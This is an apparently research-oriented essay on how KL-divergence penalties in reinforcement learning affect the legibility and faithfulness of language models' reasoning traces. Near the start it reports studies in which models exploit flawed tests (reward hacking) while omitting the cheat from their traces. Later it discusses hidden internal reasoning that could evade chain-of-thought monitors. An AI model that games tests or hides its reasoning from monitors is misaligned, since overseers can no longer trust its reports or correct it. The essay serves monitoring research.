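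If the model had to work out the cheat in writing, it could not keep KL low by leaving the cheat out of its trace. UK AISI expects that the reward for passing would then force the trace to describe the cheat. But models may rarely need to reason in writing to find a cheat. When UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini in several test environments with known flaws, the models almost always found the flaws without reasoning first.

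### Suppression and its rivals

Golechha and colleagues currently hypothesize that the model would otherwise tend to write about the cheat, but the penalty suppresses the tokens that describe it. In support, they found that unfaithfulness fell by roughly half when they applied the penalty only to the output tokens. Suppression doesn't explain the remaining half, because a penalty on the output code doesn't directly penalize what the trace describes.

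They consider three other explanations:

- **Habit.** The starting model may already tend to write about honest problem-solving, perhaps because of its earlier training. This fits Qwen, whose traces were mostly unfaithful even without the penalty. It doesn't explain why the penalty made a difference to Olmo.
- **Memorisation.** The same three cheats work on almost every problem, so a model could learn them as a reflex that needs no reasoning. But Olmo faced the same three cheats without the penalty and still described them.
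- **Hidden reasoning.** The model may work out the cheat in its internal activations, with no role for the trace. This is hard to distinguish from memorisation. The researchers would expect such a model to misbehave more widely in other tests, and the models with unfaithful traces did not.

In those other tests, models that cheated with faithful traces behaved badly about three times as often as models that cheated with unfaithful ones. The researchers suggest that a model that writes about its cheating may absorb the bad behaviour more deeply. If so, the runs that are easiest to monitor could also produce worse-behaved models.

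The effect of the penalty is better established than its mechanism, since the Olmo runs differed only in the penalty and the effect appeared in all three seeds. It is unclear how far the effect generalises, because the three flaws were easy to exploit and the same on every problem. The researchers call for tests with bigger models and more realistic environments. They don't know whether leading companies use KL penalties, and say those companies' models may be more faithful to begin with. They are also unsure whether rewarding faithfulness is safe, because a model might learn to satisfy the judge instead.

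Other parts of training could affect the trace in the same way. UK AISI lists entropy bonuses and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's probabilities on text the first model wrote. Golechha and colleagues think developers who claim not to train on the chain of thought should disclose these pressures too.

Low KL on a trace is therefore weaker evidence in a run that penalised KL, because training directly rewarded low KL. Comparing KL on the code with KL on the reasoning might help flag runs with cheating. But honest improvement at programming could also change the code more than the reasoning, so the comparison would need testing on runs without cheating.

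### Traces that explain very little

A trace can also become uninformative without intent to mislead. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the sufficiency and causal importance of its traces. To test sufficiency, they deleted the answer from each trace and asked GPT-4o-mini to recover it, once with the question and once without. They counted the trace as sufficient if the two answers matched. To test causal importance, they cut each trace short at every token and measured how much the trained model's probability of its own answer changed.

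After training, sufficiency had fallen on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance on 19. On some puzzles, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate results. In an extreme case, a small Llama model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions as its entire trace for a number puzzle.

Nothing in these traces should be very improbable under a base model. Suppose the base model gives the first word of the placeholder a probability of 0.01 and the rest of the copied text a probability near 1. If the policy always writes the placeholder, the KL for the whole trace is about 4.6 nats, even though the trace contains nothing about the puzzle. The model may no longer have needed to write anything. Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without a trace, and these did about as well on tasks where both measures ended very low.

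To test a remedy, they chose eight tasks on which both scores were close to zero and applied SFT on 64 worked solutions before RLVR. Sufficiency ended at about 0.65 with SFT, compared with less than 0.1 without it. SFT tends to move a model further from its base than RLVR does, so the more informative traces may have had the higher KL.

### Familiar words with new meanings

A trace that sets out every step can still mislead if its words have changed meaning. Researchers studied such changes before reasoning models existed, using pairs of neural networks that had to communicate to earn a reward.

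*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift in a game where a speaker network describes one of two pictures and a listener network has to pick it out. In structural drift, the messages stop being fluent and grammatical. In semantic drift, their literal meaning stops matching the picture. In pragmatic drift, the listener interprets a message differently from how a person would.

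The researchers started with an image-captioning network as the speaker, then trained it on the game's reward. The table shows the effect of adding a penalty on KL divergence from the original captioner. The first column gives the average log-probability of a message under a separate language model, where values closer to zero mean more fluent text.

| Speaker | Log-probability | Success with the listener network | Success with people |
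|---|---|---|---|
| Original captioner | −8.63 | 77% | 78% |
| Reward, no KL penalty | −442.00 | 82% | 62% |
| Reward with KL penalty | −11.75 | 79% | 69% |

Without the penalty, the speaker produced messages such as "it is camping camping". The penalty restored most of the speaker's fluency but less than half of its lost success with people. With the penalty, one message was "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English but wrong about the picture.

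Another speaker in the study drew 20 captions from the frozen captioner and learned only which one to send. This selection can make any caption at most 20 times as probable, so KL from the distribution it sampled cannot exceed $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats per message. Despite this tight limit, the speaker sometimes changed the meaning of words, as when it used "tree" to refer to the ground. These lapses were occasional, since overall it did slightly better with people than the captioner, at 81%.

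Fluent and accurate text can also mislead people when it carries a meaning that only readers who share its conventions can recover. Lazaridou and colleagues restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the picture. As they let training adjust more of the two networks, the speaker's success with the listener network rose from 88% to 96%, while its success with people fell from 92% to 88%. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener still chose correctly, so the two networks had apparently given the sentence an extra meaning that a person could not know.

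*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) reports a similar gap between fluency and meaning in translation. One network translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. The researchers scored the intermediate English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a correct reference translation.

| Training | BLEU for the English | BLEU for the German |
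|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Plus a reward for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Plus a reward for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The reward for probable English came from a language model, so it acted on surprisal, the part of KL that a reader could notice. With that reward alone, the English was slightly more probable but a worse translation than when the researchers also rewarded it for matching a picture. In one example, it left out the colour of a man's jacket.

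Lee and colleagues also saw words change meaning. One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases, although nothing in its training data connected the two. This happened mainly when training did not include the reward for probable English, and the surrounding text was garbled, so KL would probably have been high. A change of meaning is harder to detect with KL when the new use suits the context. In a problem about grooming a dog, a base model might give "dog" a probability of 0.05 where "grooming" belongs. A policy that always writes "dog" there adds 3.0 nats of KL at that token, which averages to 0.015 nats per token over a 200-token solution.

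Sullivan and Koller describe a case in which KL on the trace could be zero. Suppose people usually get a certain problem wrong, and training raises the model's accuracy without changing its traces. The model would then write the usual mistaken argument followed by the right answer. Sullivan and Koller infer that the meaning of the trace has drifted, but one could equally call the trace unfaithful, since the argument no longer leads to the answer. If the base model gave the right answer a probability of 0.01 after such a trace, and the trained model always gives it, the KL is 4.6 nats, all of it from the answer.

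### When the base model adapts to the trace

The base model predicts each token from the text the policy has already written, so once a trace turns odd, the base model may assign higher probability to further odd text. KL per token may then fall even though the trace is no clearer.

In GPT-6 Astra's game notes, for example, most language models would assign a low probability to the first line of the form `extend8 to3; retract10 to2`. After 50 such lines, a base model would probably assign a high probability to another. A person who had read from the beginning might also have learned the notation by then, so some of the fall in KL could reflect a real gain in readability. But a monitor who opened the trace at line 50 would find that line as cryptic as the first.

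A simple model shows how little a lasting change of style can cost. Suppose the base model's predictions are a mixture of many styles, and that it initially gives a weight of $w$ to the one that the policy adopts. Any text then has at least $w$ times the probability under the base that it has under the policy, so

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\ge w\,\pi(y\mid x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\ln\frac1w$$

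This limit applies to the whole trace, whatever its length. If the base model gives the style a weight of one in a million, total KL is at most 13.8 nats, or about 0.0014 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. Most of that KL comes from the early tokens, before the preceding text has made the style likely under the base model.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in a dialogue experiment. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. The purely pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference for KL. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and the agent's design kept its total KL per conversation within 10 or 20 nats.

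With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment scorer treated as neutral and gave half marks. The first few empty replies used up much of the limit, but after them the base model assigned silence a high probability, so further empty replies added little KL. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which added KL only once and made room for more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence with moderate success.

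Average KL per token would have been misleading here. In longer conversations, the same limit on total KL meant a lower KL per token, but empty replies were about as frequent with the 10-nat limit and more frequent with the 20-nat limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL. That advice is harder to apply to reasoning traces, because total KL also grows when a trace gets longer but no odder.

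A literature search found no experiment that tests for this adaptation in reasoning traces, so only an argument supports it there. The adaptation should also depend on the kind of oddness. Silence and regular notation follow patterns that a base model can learn from context. After a fragment like "Ear illusions", the base model may spread its probability over many possible next words, and KL will stay high if the policy puts most of its probability on one.

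Researchers could test whether the base model adapts to a trace's style by measuring its surprisal at an odd passage twice, first after the real trace and then after a plain-language version of the same steps. If surprisal is much higher after the plain-language version, the base model had adapted to the style.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

The mixture argument does not establish how much probability a base model gives to a strange style. Cohen and colleagues argue that in unfamiliar situations the model must give a fair amount of probability to any behaviour that is simple to describe, including things that people would never do.

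Their proof concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every program that could have produced its data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. One such program behaves like a person until some event happens for the first time, then does whatever earns the most reward. Until the event, it makes the same predictions as the program that always behaves like a person, so data from before the event can't lower its weight relative to that program's. Its weight is lower only because it needs extra code to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. If this code takes 30 bits, the policy's KL from the imitator is at most 20.8 nats, however long the policy runs.

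More training data helps because it leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened, but in theory the safe limit on KL rises extremely slowly as data is added. The imitator can't be run on any real computer, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Their experiment supports part of the argument. An allowance of 10 nats permits behaviour that the base model gives a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The agent seems to have exploited the probability that the base model still gives to a simple pattern, rather than something people commonly do.

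Training the base model to imitate people makes the KL from people to the base model small, and a KL penalty makes the KL from the policy to the base model small. Cohen and colleagues point out that the KL from the policy to people can still be infinite, which weakens the case for using the base model in place of human language. Suppose people never write a certain phrase at some point, while the base model and the policy both write it 1% of the time and otherwise match people. The KL from people to the base model is then about 0.01 nats and the KL from the policy to the base model is zero, but the KL from the policy to people is infinite.

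One proposal is to measure KL from a more cautious imitator. This imitator assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the data, and asks a person for help when those explanations disagree. With high probability, a limit on KL from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on KL from the people it learned from. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

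The very hard problems used in RLVR may be unfamiliar to a base model, since few people have written out solutions to them. Even so, the theorem applies to legibility only by analogy. It concerns policies that pursue reward in ways people would not, so an obscure trace is relevant only if obscurity helps the policy earn more reward.

### Reasoning that is never written

KL compares the probabilities of written tokens, so it cannot measure reasoning that a model does internally without writing it down. Models can now solve harder problems this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. The full paper adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

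One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any steps. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Previously tested models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning could instead write a short, conventional explanation to which the base model assigns high probability. KL on the trace would then be low whether or not the explanation was true. The answer might still add some KL if the base model would rarely have given it, but that sign disappears if the base model can also solve the problem this way. The cheating models could have written such explanations too, since they could exploit the flaws without first writing about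 them.

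## Can a limit on KL hold drift down without limiting reward?

In theory, a limit on reverse KL can hold drift down without limiting reward if the base model sometimes solves the problem. Sullivan and Koller proved that any limit on language drift also limits reward, but they measure drift with forward KL, which increases when a model stops making people's mistakes.

### Three theorems about drift

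Sullivan and Koller define language drift as forward KL from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the unknown distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a prompt. Drift is large when the model gives low probability to texts people would write. The proofs assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has at least a tiny probability under $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$.

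Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. To prove it, they imagine a policy that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. They mix this policy with the starting model, whose share shrinks from a half to a third to a quarter and so on. Expected reward never falls as the share shrinks, so this series of mixtures counts as an RLVR run under their definition. All the other traces that people might write keep losing probability, and drift goes to infinity.

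By the second theorem, SFT permits only a finite amount of drift. In an SFT run, as Sullivan and Koller define it, the model's average surprisal at the training texts never rises, so the model stays within a fixed KL of those texts. The texts are a fixed KL from human language, and together these facts limit the drift. The limit can be enormous. If people are a million times more likely to write some text than the training distribution is to contain it, the limit in the proof is about a million nats or more. Sullivan and Koller accept that an SFT run can drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

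By the third theorem, loosening any limit on drift allows more reward. Mixing a little of an always-correct policy into the best policy within the limit produces a policy that earns more reward. This mixture must lie outside the limit, because no policy within it earns more than the best one. The always-correct policy has infinite drift because it never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give, so the argument works for every finite limit.

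### Infinite drift in plain English

By this definition, a model that writes perfectly clearly can have infinite drift. Suppose a model always answers a question with the same correct, readable proof. Its drift is infinite because it gives zero probability to everything else people write, including other good proofs. The first theorem doesn't depend on the trace being strange either, since drift would still go to infinity if the imagined policy wrote this clear proof.

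Reverse KL from human language would be finite in both cases. For a policy that always writes the same text, reverse KL equals the surprisal of that text under $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$. This could reach thousands of nats for a strange trace and would be far lower for a common proof, so reverse KL at least separates them.

Sullivan and Koller leave open how steeply reward rises with drift, and they did not test the third theorem in an experiment. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a way to calculate the part of the cost that no model can avoid. It splits the forward KL between a reference and a policy into three terms, and the same split works for human language. Let $h$ be the share of people's responses that are correct and $R$ the share of the model's:

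$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{HL}}\|\pi)=\underbrace{h\ln\frac{h}{R}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-R}}_{\text{success rate}}+\underbrace{h\,\mathrm{KL}(P^+_{\mathrm{HL}}\|\pi^+)}_{\text{correct responses}}+\underbrace{(1-h)\,\mathrm{KL}(P^-_{\mathrm{HL}}\|\pi^-)}_{\text{incorrect responses}}$$

The plus and minus signs mark the distributions within correct and incorrect responses. If a model's correct responses are distributed like people's correct responses, and its incorrect responses like people's incorrect ones, but it is right more often, the last two terms of its drift are zero and all of the drift comes from the success rate.

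That first term goes to infinity as $R$ approaches 1, but slowly. If people solve a problem half the time, a model that solves it 99% of the time needs only 1.6 nats of drift for the whole response, and one that solves it 99.9999% of the time needs 6.2. A limit of 10 nats would force the model to get about five answers in ten billion wrong. If people solve the problem only 1% of the time, the same limit would force about four wrong answers in 100,000.

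The third theorem is therefore correct, but the loss of reward it guarantees may be too small to measure. Sullivan and Koller suggest that the theorem may explain why DeepSeek's reward for consistent language slightly reduced performance. A more likely explanation is that training with the extra reward led to worse solutions, since the theorem alone does not imply a measurable loss.

### When a right answer implies a changed meaning

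Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They concede that the drift in the third theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they point to the case described earlier, in which a model writes the mistaken argument people usually make and then gives the right answer. They count this as drift in what the trace means.

The reply applies only if the traces stay the same. A model can also earn more reward without giving any word a new meaning, by writing the correct arguments that people write only occasionally. Even on a problem nobody has solved, it could set out a new argument in ordinary mathematical English.

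Suppose people solve a problem 1% of the time and the model gives the right answer 99% of the time. The model might write people's correct solutions, or it might keep their faulty arguments and attach right answers to them. Forward KL hardly distinguishes these cases, at 4.50 nats for the first and 4.55 for the second. Reverse KL from human language distinguishes them better. If people attach the right answer to a faulty argument one time in a million, reverse KL is 4.5 nats in the first case and 13.5 in the second.

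### The minimum cost in reverse KL

Now take the base model as the reference. Suppose it solves a problem with probability $p$, and a policy copies only its correct responses, in their original proportions. Each of these responses becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so reverse KL is $\ln(1/p)$. For any other policy that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)+\ln\frac1p$$

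The first term on the right is never negative, so $\ln(1/p)$ is the lowest KL divergence from the base model that a policy with full reward can have. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the policy that achieves this minimum the filtered model, and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) derives the same minimum.

A limit on reverse KL doesn't reduce the achievable reward on a problem if the limit is at least $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the base model solves the problem. The trained model can then succeed every time using only traces that the base model could have written. This threshold is 4.6 nats if the base model solves the problem 1% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it succeeds once in a million attempts. A tighter limit does reduce the achievable reward. With a limit of 10 nats and a one-in-a-million problem, the best possible success rate is about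 76%.

A penalty differs a little from a limit because it pulls the policy toward the base model even when KL is low. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives the ideal policy's success rate under each kind of penalty. For reverse KL, the log-odds of success rise by $1/\beta$. The table applies the paper's formulas to a reward of 1 or 0.

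| Base model's success rate | $\beta$ | Success with reverse KL penalty | Success with forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 2.2% | 90.0% |
| One in a million | 0.001 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The forward penalty reduces reward somewhat even on easy problems, because it penalizes the policy for abandoning the base model's wrong answers. The reverse penalty has almost no effect on reward until the problem becomes too hard for the chosen $\beta$, and then it removes nearly all the reward. Jiao and colleagues' stronger penalty used k3 in the loss, which acts much like forward KL, so the direction of the penalty may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

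### What the filtered model inherits

After filtering, a model's wording is only as clear as that of the base model's correct responses. If 2% of those are garbled, 2% of the filtered model's responses are garbled too. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that this holds at any penalty strength.

On hard problems, filtering for correct answers can preserve bad reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so suppose the base model reaches the right answer by luck once in a thousand attempts and by sound reasoning once in a million. About 99.9% of its correct responses then contain faulty reasoning, and so do about 99.9% of the filtered model's responses. The filtered model's KL divergence from the base model is only 6.9 nats, while a policy that earned full reward through sound reasoning alone would need 13.8 nats. The lowest-KL way to earn full reward therefore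 mostly produces wrong traces followed by right answers, which is the outcome Sullivan and Koller worry about.

Filtering can also lower average legibility without changing the mix of correct traces on any problem. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem 90% of the time, with 1% of its correct traces garbled, and a hard problem 1% of the time, with half of them garbled. Over both problems, 1.5% of its correct traces are garbled. The filtered model solves both every time, so half of its correct traces come from the hard problem and the garbled share rises to 25.5%. *Wrong the Same Way* found a smaller effect of this kind in its study of reward hacking, where filtering alone raised a pooled share by 0.057. Researchers should therefore compare legibility problem by problem.

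The minimum KL also fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift accompanies novel tasks, because $\ln(1/p)$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. But it grows so slowly that a problem the base model is ten times less likely to solve requires only 2.3 more nats, which is tiny over a long trace. If novel tasks produce badly garbled traces, the minimum KL is unlikely to be the main reason.

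### Why training may pay more

Training is not guaranteed to find the filtered model. RL tends toward low-KL solutions, but practical runs seem to use far more KL than necessary. Jiao and colleagues roughly estimated that their tandem model, the one with less drift, had a KL of 0.03 nats per token, or 30 nats over a 1,000-token trace. That is more than twice the minimum for a problem the base model solves once in a million attempts.

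One reason is that the filtered model can be hard for a network to represent. The network has to keep many correct responses in exact proportion, which can be harder than memorising a single correct response token by token. Dymetman argues that a weak KL penalty pushes training towards memorising a single response, because any gain in accuracy outweighs the extra KL.

Dymetman illustrated this with sequences of three symbols, in which a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. About 35% of the base model's sequences were correct. Each symbol the policy generated depended only on the previous one, so the policy could not represent the filtered model. At $\beta=0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on one of them. If all 27 sequences were equally likely under the base model, the KL divergence from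 it would be 1.1 nats for the filtered model and 3.3 nats for a policy that always produced the same sequence.

A language model can look back at earlier tokens, so it does not face this exact obstacle. Dymetman still saw collapse under weak penalties, even when the policy could represent the filtered model. Collapse onto a clear solution would not harm a reader, but a weak penalty does little to stop training from settling on an odd solution that happened to become more likely early in training.

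On very hard problems, the reward gives almost no guidance. If the base model solves a problem once in a million tries, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 0.0016%. Sullivan and Koller suggest that such sparse rewards kept their Gemma model from drifting as far as Llama. A model that learns to solve these problems probably does so using skills it learned on easier ones, and the filtering argument doesn't cover how its language will change along the way.

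### Penalising changes only among correct responses

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes a penalty called CoKL, which compares only the policy's correct responses with the base model's. It does not penalize moving probability from wrong answers to right ones. At any penalty strength, the ideal policy is therefore the base model filtered to its correct responses, which earns full reward.

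The researchers tested how well CoKL prevents forgetting. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics and then on general chat, using each penalty to preserve mathematical ability. In the table, 100 is the mathematics score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training with no penalty.

| Penalty | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all responses | 68 | 26 | −340 |
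| Forward KL, all responses | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| Reverse KL, correct responses only | 48 | 5 | 4 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

CoKL also matched or slightly beat the chat scores of the run without a penalty. The reverse KL penalty on all responses made the largest model forget far more than no penalty did, so the theory poorly predicts how well these penalties work in practice.

The study did not measure legibility. CoKL uses forward KL, which barely depends on how strange a new phrase is, so it might preserve the variety of correct solutions better than it preserves their wording. CoKL also cannot help when the base model has no correct responses to imitate.

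### How weak the usual penalties are

KL coefficients have fallen as researchers moved from human preferences to verifiable rewards. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, human ratings were best when $\beta$ was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, a tenth of that or less. NVIDIA used 0.0001 in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

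By the earlier calculation, a trace can reach 1,000 nats with DeepSeek's coefficient before the penalty cancels a reward of 1. With NVIDIA's coefficient, it can reach 10,000 nats. In a 10,000-token trace, that is an average of one nat per token, enough to fill the trace with odd wording.

GRPO weakens the penalty further on hard problems. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which enlarges the reward signal when successes are rare. If one response in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, so relative to the reward, the penalty is about a quarter as strong as it would be without the division.

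Some developers set the strength of the KL penalty by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. DeepSeek relied on other tools to keep the language consistent, including a separate language reward. It also found that it helped to exclude very unlikely tokens during sampling and apply the same exclusions during the update.

Other teams have dropped the penalty. According to a lecture from the RLHF Book, the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. The team behind TMax, a terminal agent, found that a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered reward, so it set $\beta$ to zero in its final recipe.

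### When the reference moves

A fixed reference can limit progress in a long training run. NVIDIA's researchers saw the KL term increasingly dominate the loss, so the policy's updates shrank. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. The run in *DeepSeek-R1* instead used a fixed schedule of replacements, which divided it into 26 stretches.

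After developers replace the reference model, the penalty measures drift only from the new reference, which already has any odd habits the model has learned. Suppose the odds of a strange word at some position start at 1 to 1,000 and rise tenfold in each stretch of training, and the developers replace the reference after every stretch.

| End of stretch | Probability of the odd word | KL from current reference | KL from original base |
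|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.55 | 2.76 |
| 4 | 0.909 | 0.39 | 5.98 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.06 | 6.78 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 6.89 |

By the end, the policy almost always writes the unusual word, yet its KL from the current reference is back near zero. The six values in that column add up to 1.15 nats, a sixth of the KL from the original base. A developer cannot recover that larger figure by summing the six values, because KL does not add across successive references.

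*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses the ideal case, in which training reaches the best policy in every stretch. After $i$ stretches, the result is the same as with a penalty towards the original reference that is $i$ times weaker. After 26 stretches, DeepSeek's 0.001 would be equivalent to about 0.00004. If the reward is 1 or 0, this would still not harm wording, because each stretch preserves the odds between correct responses. The danger is that real training departs from this ideal.

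In *Scaling Up RL*, the model started repeating its answers and failing to stop during the third stage of training, despite the KL penalty. The researchers dealt with this by penalising responses that did not end properly.

### Limiting drift from the sampling model

Many recent methods limit a different kind of drift, between the model that wrote a batch of responses and the model that learns from them. The two differ because the weights change while the batch is in use, and because fast text-generation software can compute slightly different probabilities than the training software does. According to the RLHF Book lecture, this mismatch has become the main cause of failure in agents that take 20 or more turns. In TMax, there was no instability below five turns, and instability increased beyond ten.

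*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes one such method, which ignores a below-average response if the average log-ratio between the sampling model and the current policy exceeds a threshold. Other recipes discard individual tokens for similar reasons. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) instead adds a KL penalty towards the sampling model to its GRPO baseline, with $\beta=0.04$. Without this penalty, the baseline collapsed when rewards were sparse.

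These methods make training more stable, but they do not keep the policy near the base model. Their reference is the sampling model, which developers replace with every batch, so small permitted steps can add up to a large change, as in the table. A report that a run "controlled KL" might refer to this kind of control, which does not show how far the policy drifted from the base.

### KL as both target and monitor

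Once training penalises KL, a low value becomes weaker evidence that the reasoning is readable, because the penalty rewards any change that lowers KL, whether or not it helps a reader. The policy can use more predictable words, but it can also become less certain, leave out an unusual but important step, or settle into a pattern that the base model learns to predict. In the UK AISI experiments, the penalised models tended to stop mentioning their cheating, which suggests that omission is a real risk.

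Some training methods leave KL with almost nothing to report. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL and adjusted $\beta$ to reach it:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the relative gap between the current KL and the target, capped at 0.2 in either direction, so $\beta$ changes by at most 2% per update. When this works, KL stays near the target however hard the reward pulls the policy away, so $\beta$ is a better indicator of that pull than KL is.

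The penalty and the log can also measure different things. Shah and colleagues show that common penalties, such as k3 in the loss, don't produce the gradient of reverse KL. Bizarre words can then raise the true KL while the penalty does little to discourage them. A developer who also logs k1 against the original base model might notice this, but one who logs only k3 against a recently replaced reference probably would not.

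KL from the original base model is easier to interpret in a run with no KL penalty. The RLHF Book lecture shows one such run, which used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had only been pretrained. Reward climbed while KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern the lecture calls healthy. The lecture adds that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. A very large KL is therefore a useful but coarse sign of failed training, and the lecture does not connect the KL curve to readability.

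Developers who want a KL penalty could keep some measures of drift out of training. They could penalise KL only on the final answer and monitor it on the trace, although UK AISI found that penalising the answer alone still made traces less faithful. They could also track the trace's surprisal under an unrelated model, or test whether readers can follow a sample of traces. Training can still affect these measures indirectly, but it doesn't directly reward the policy for improving them.
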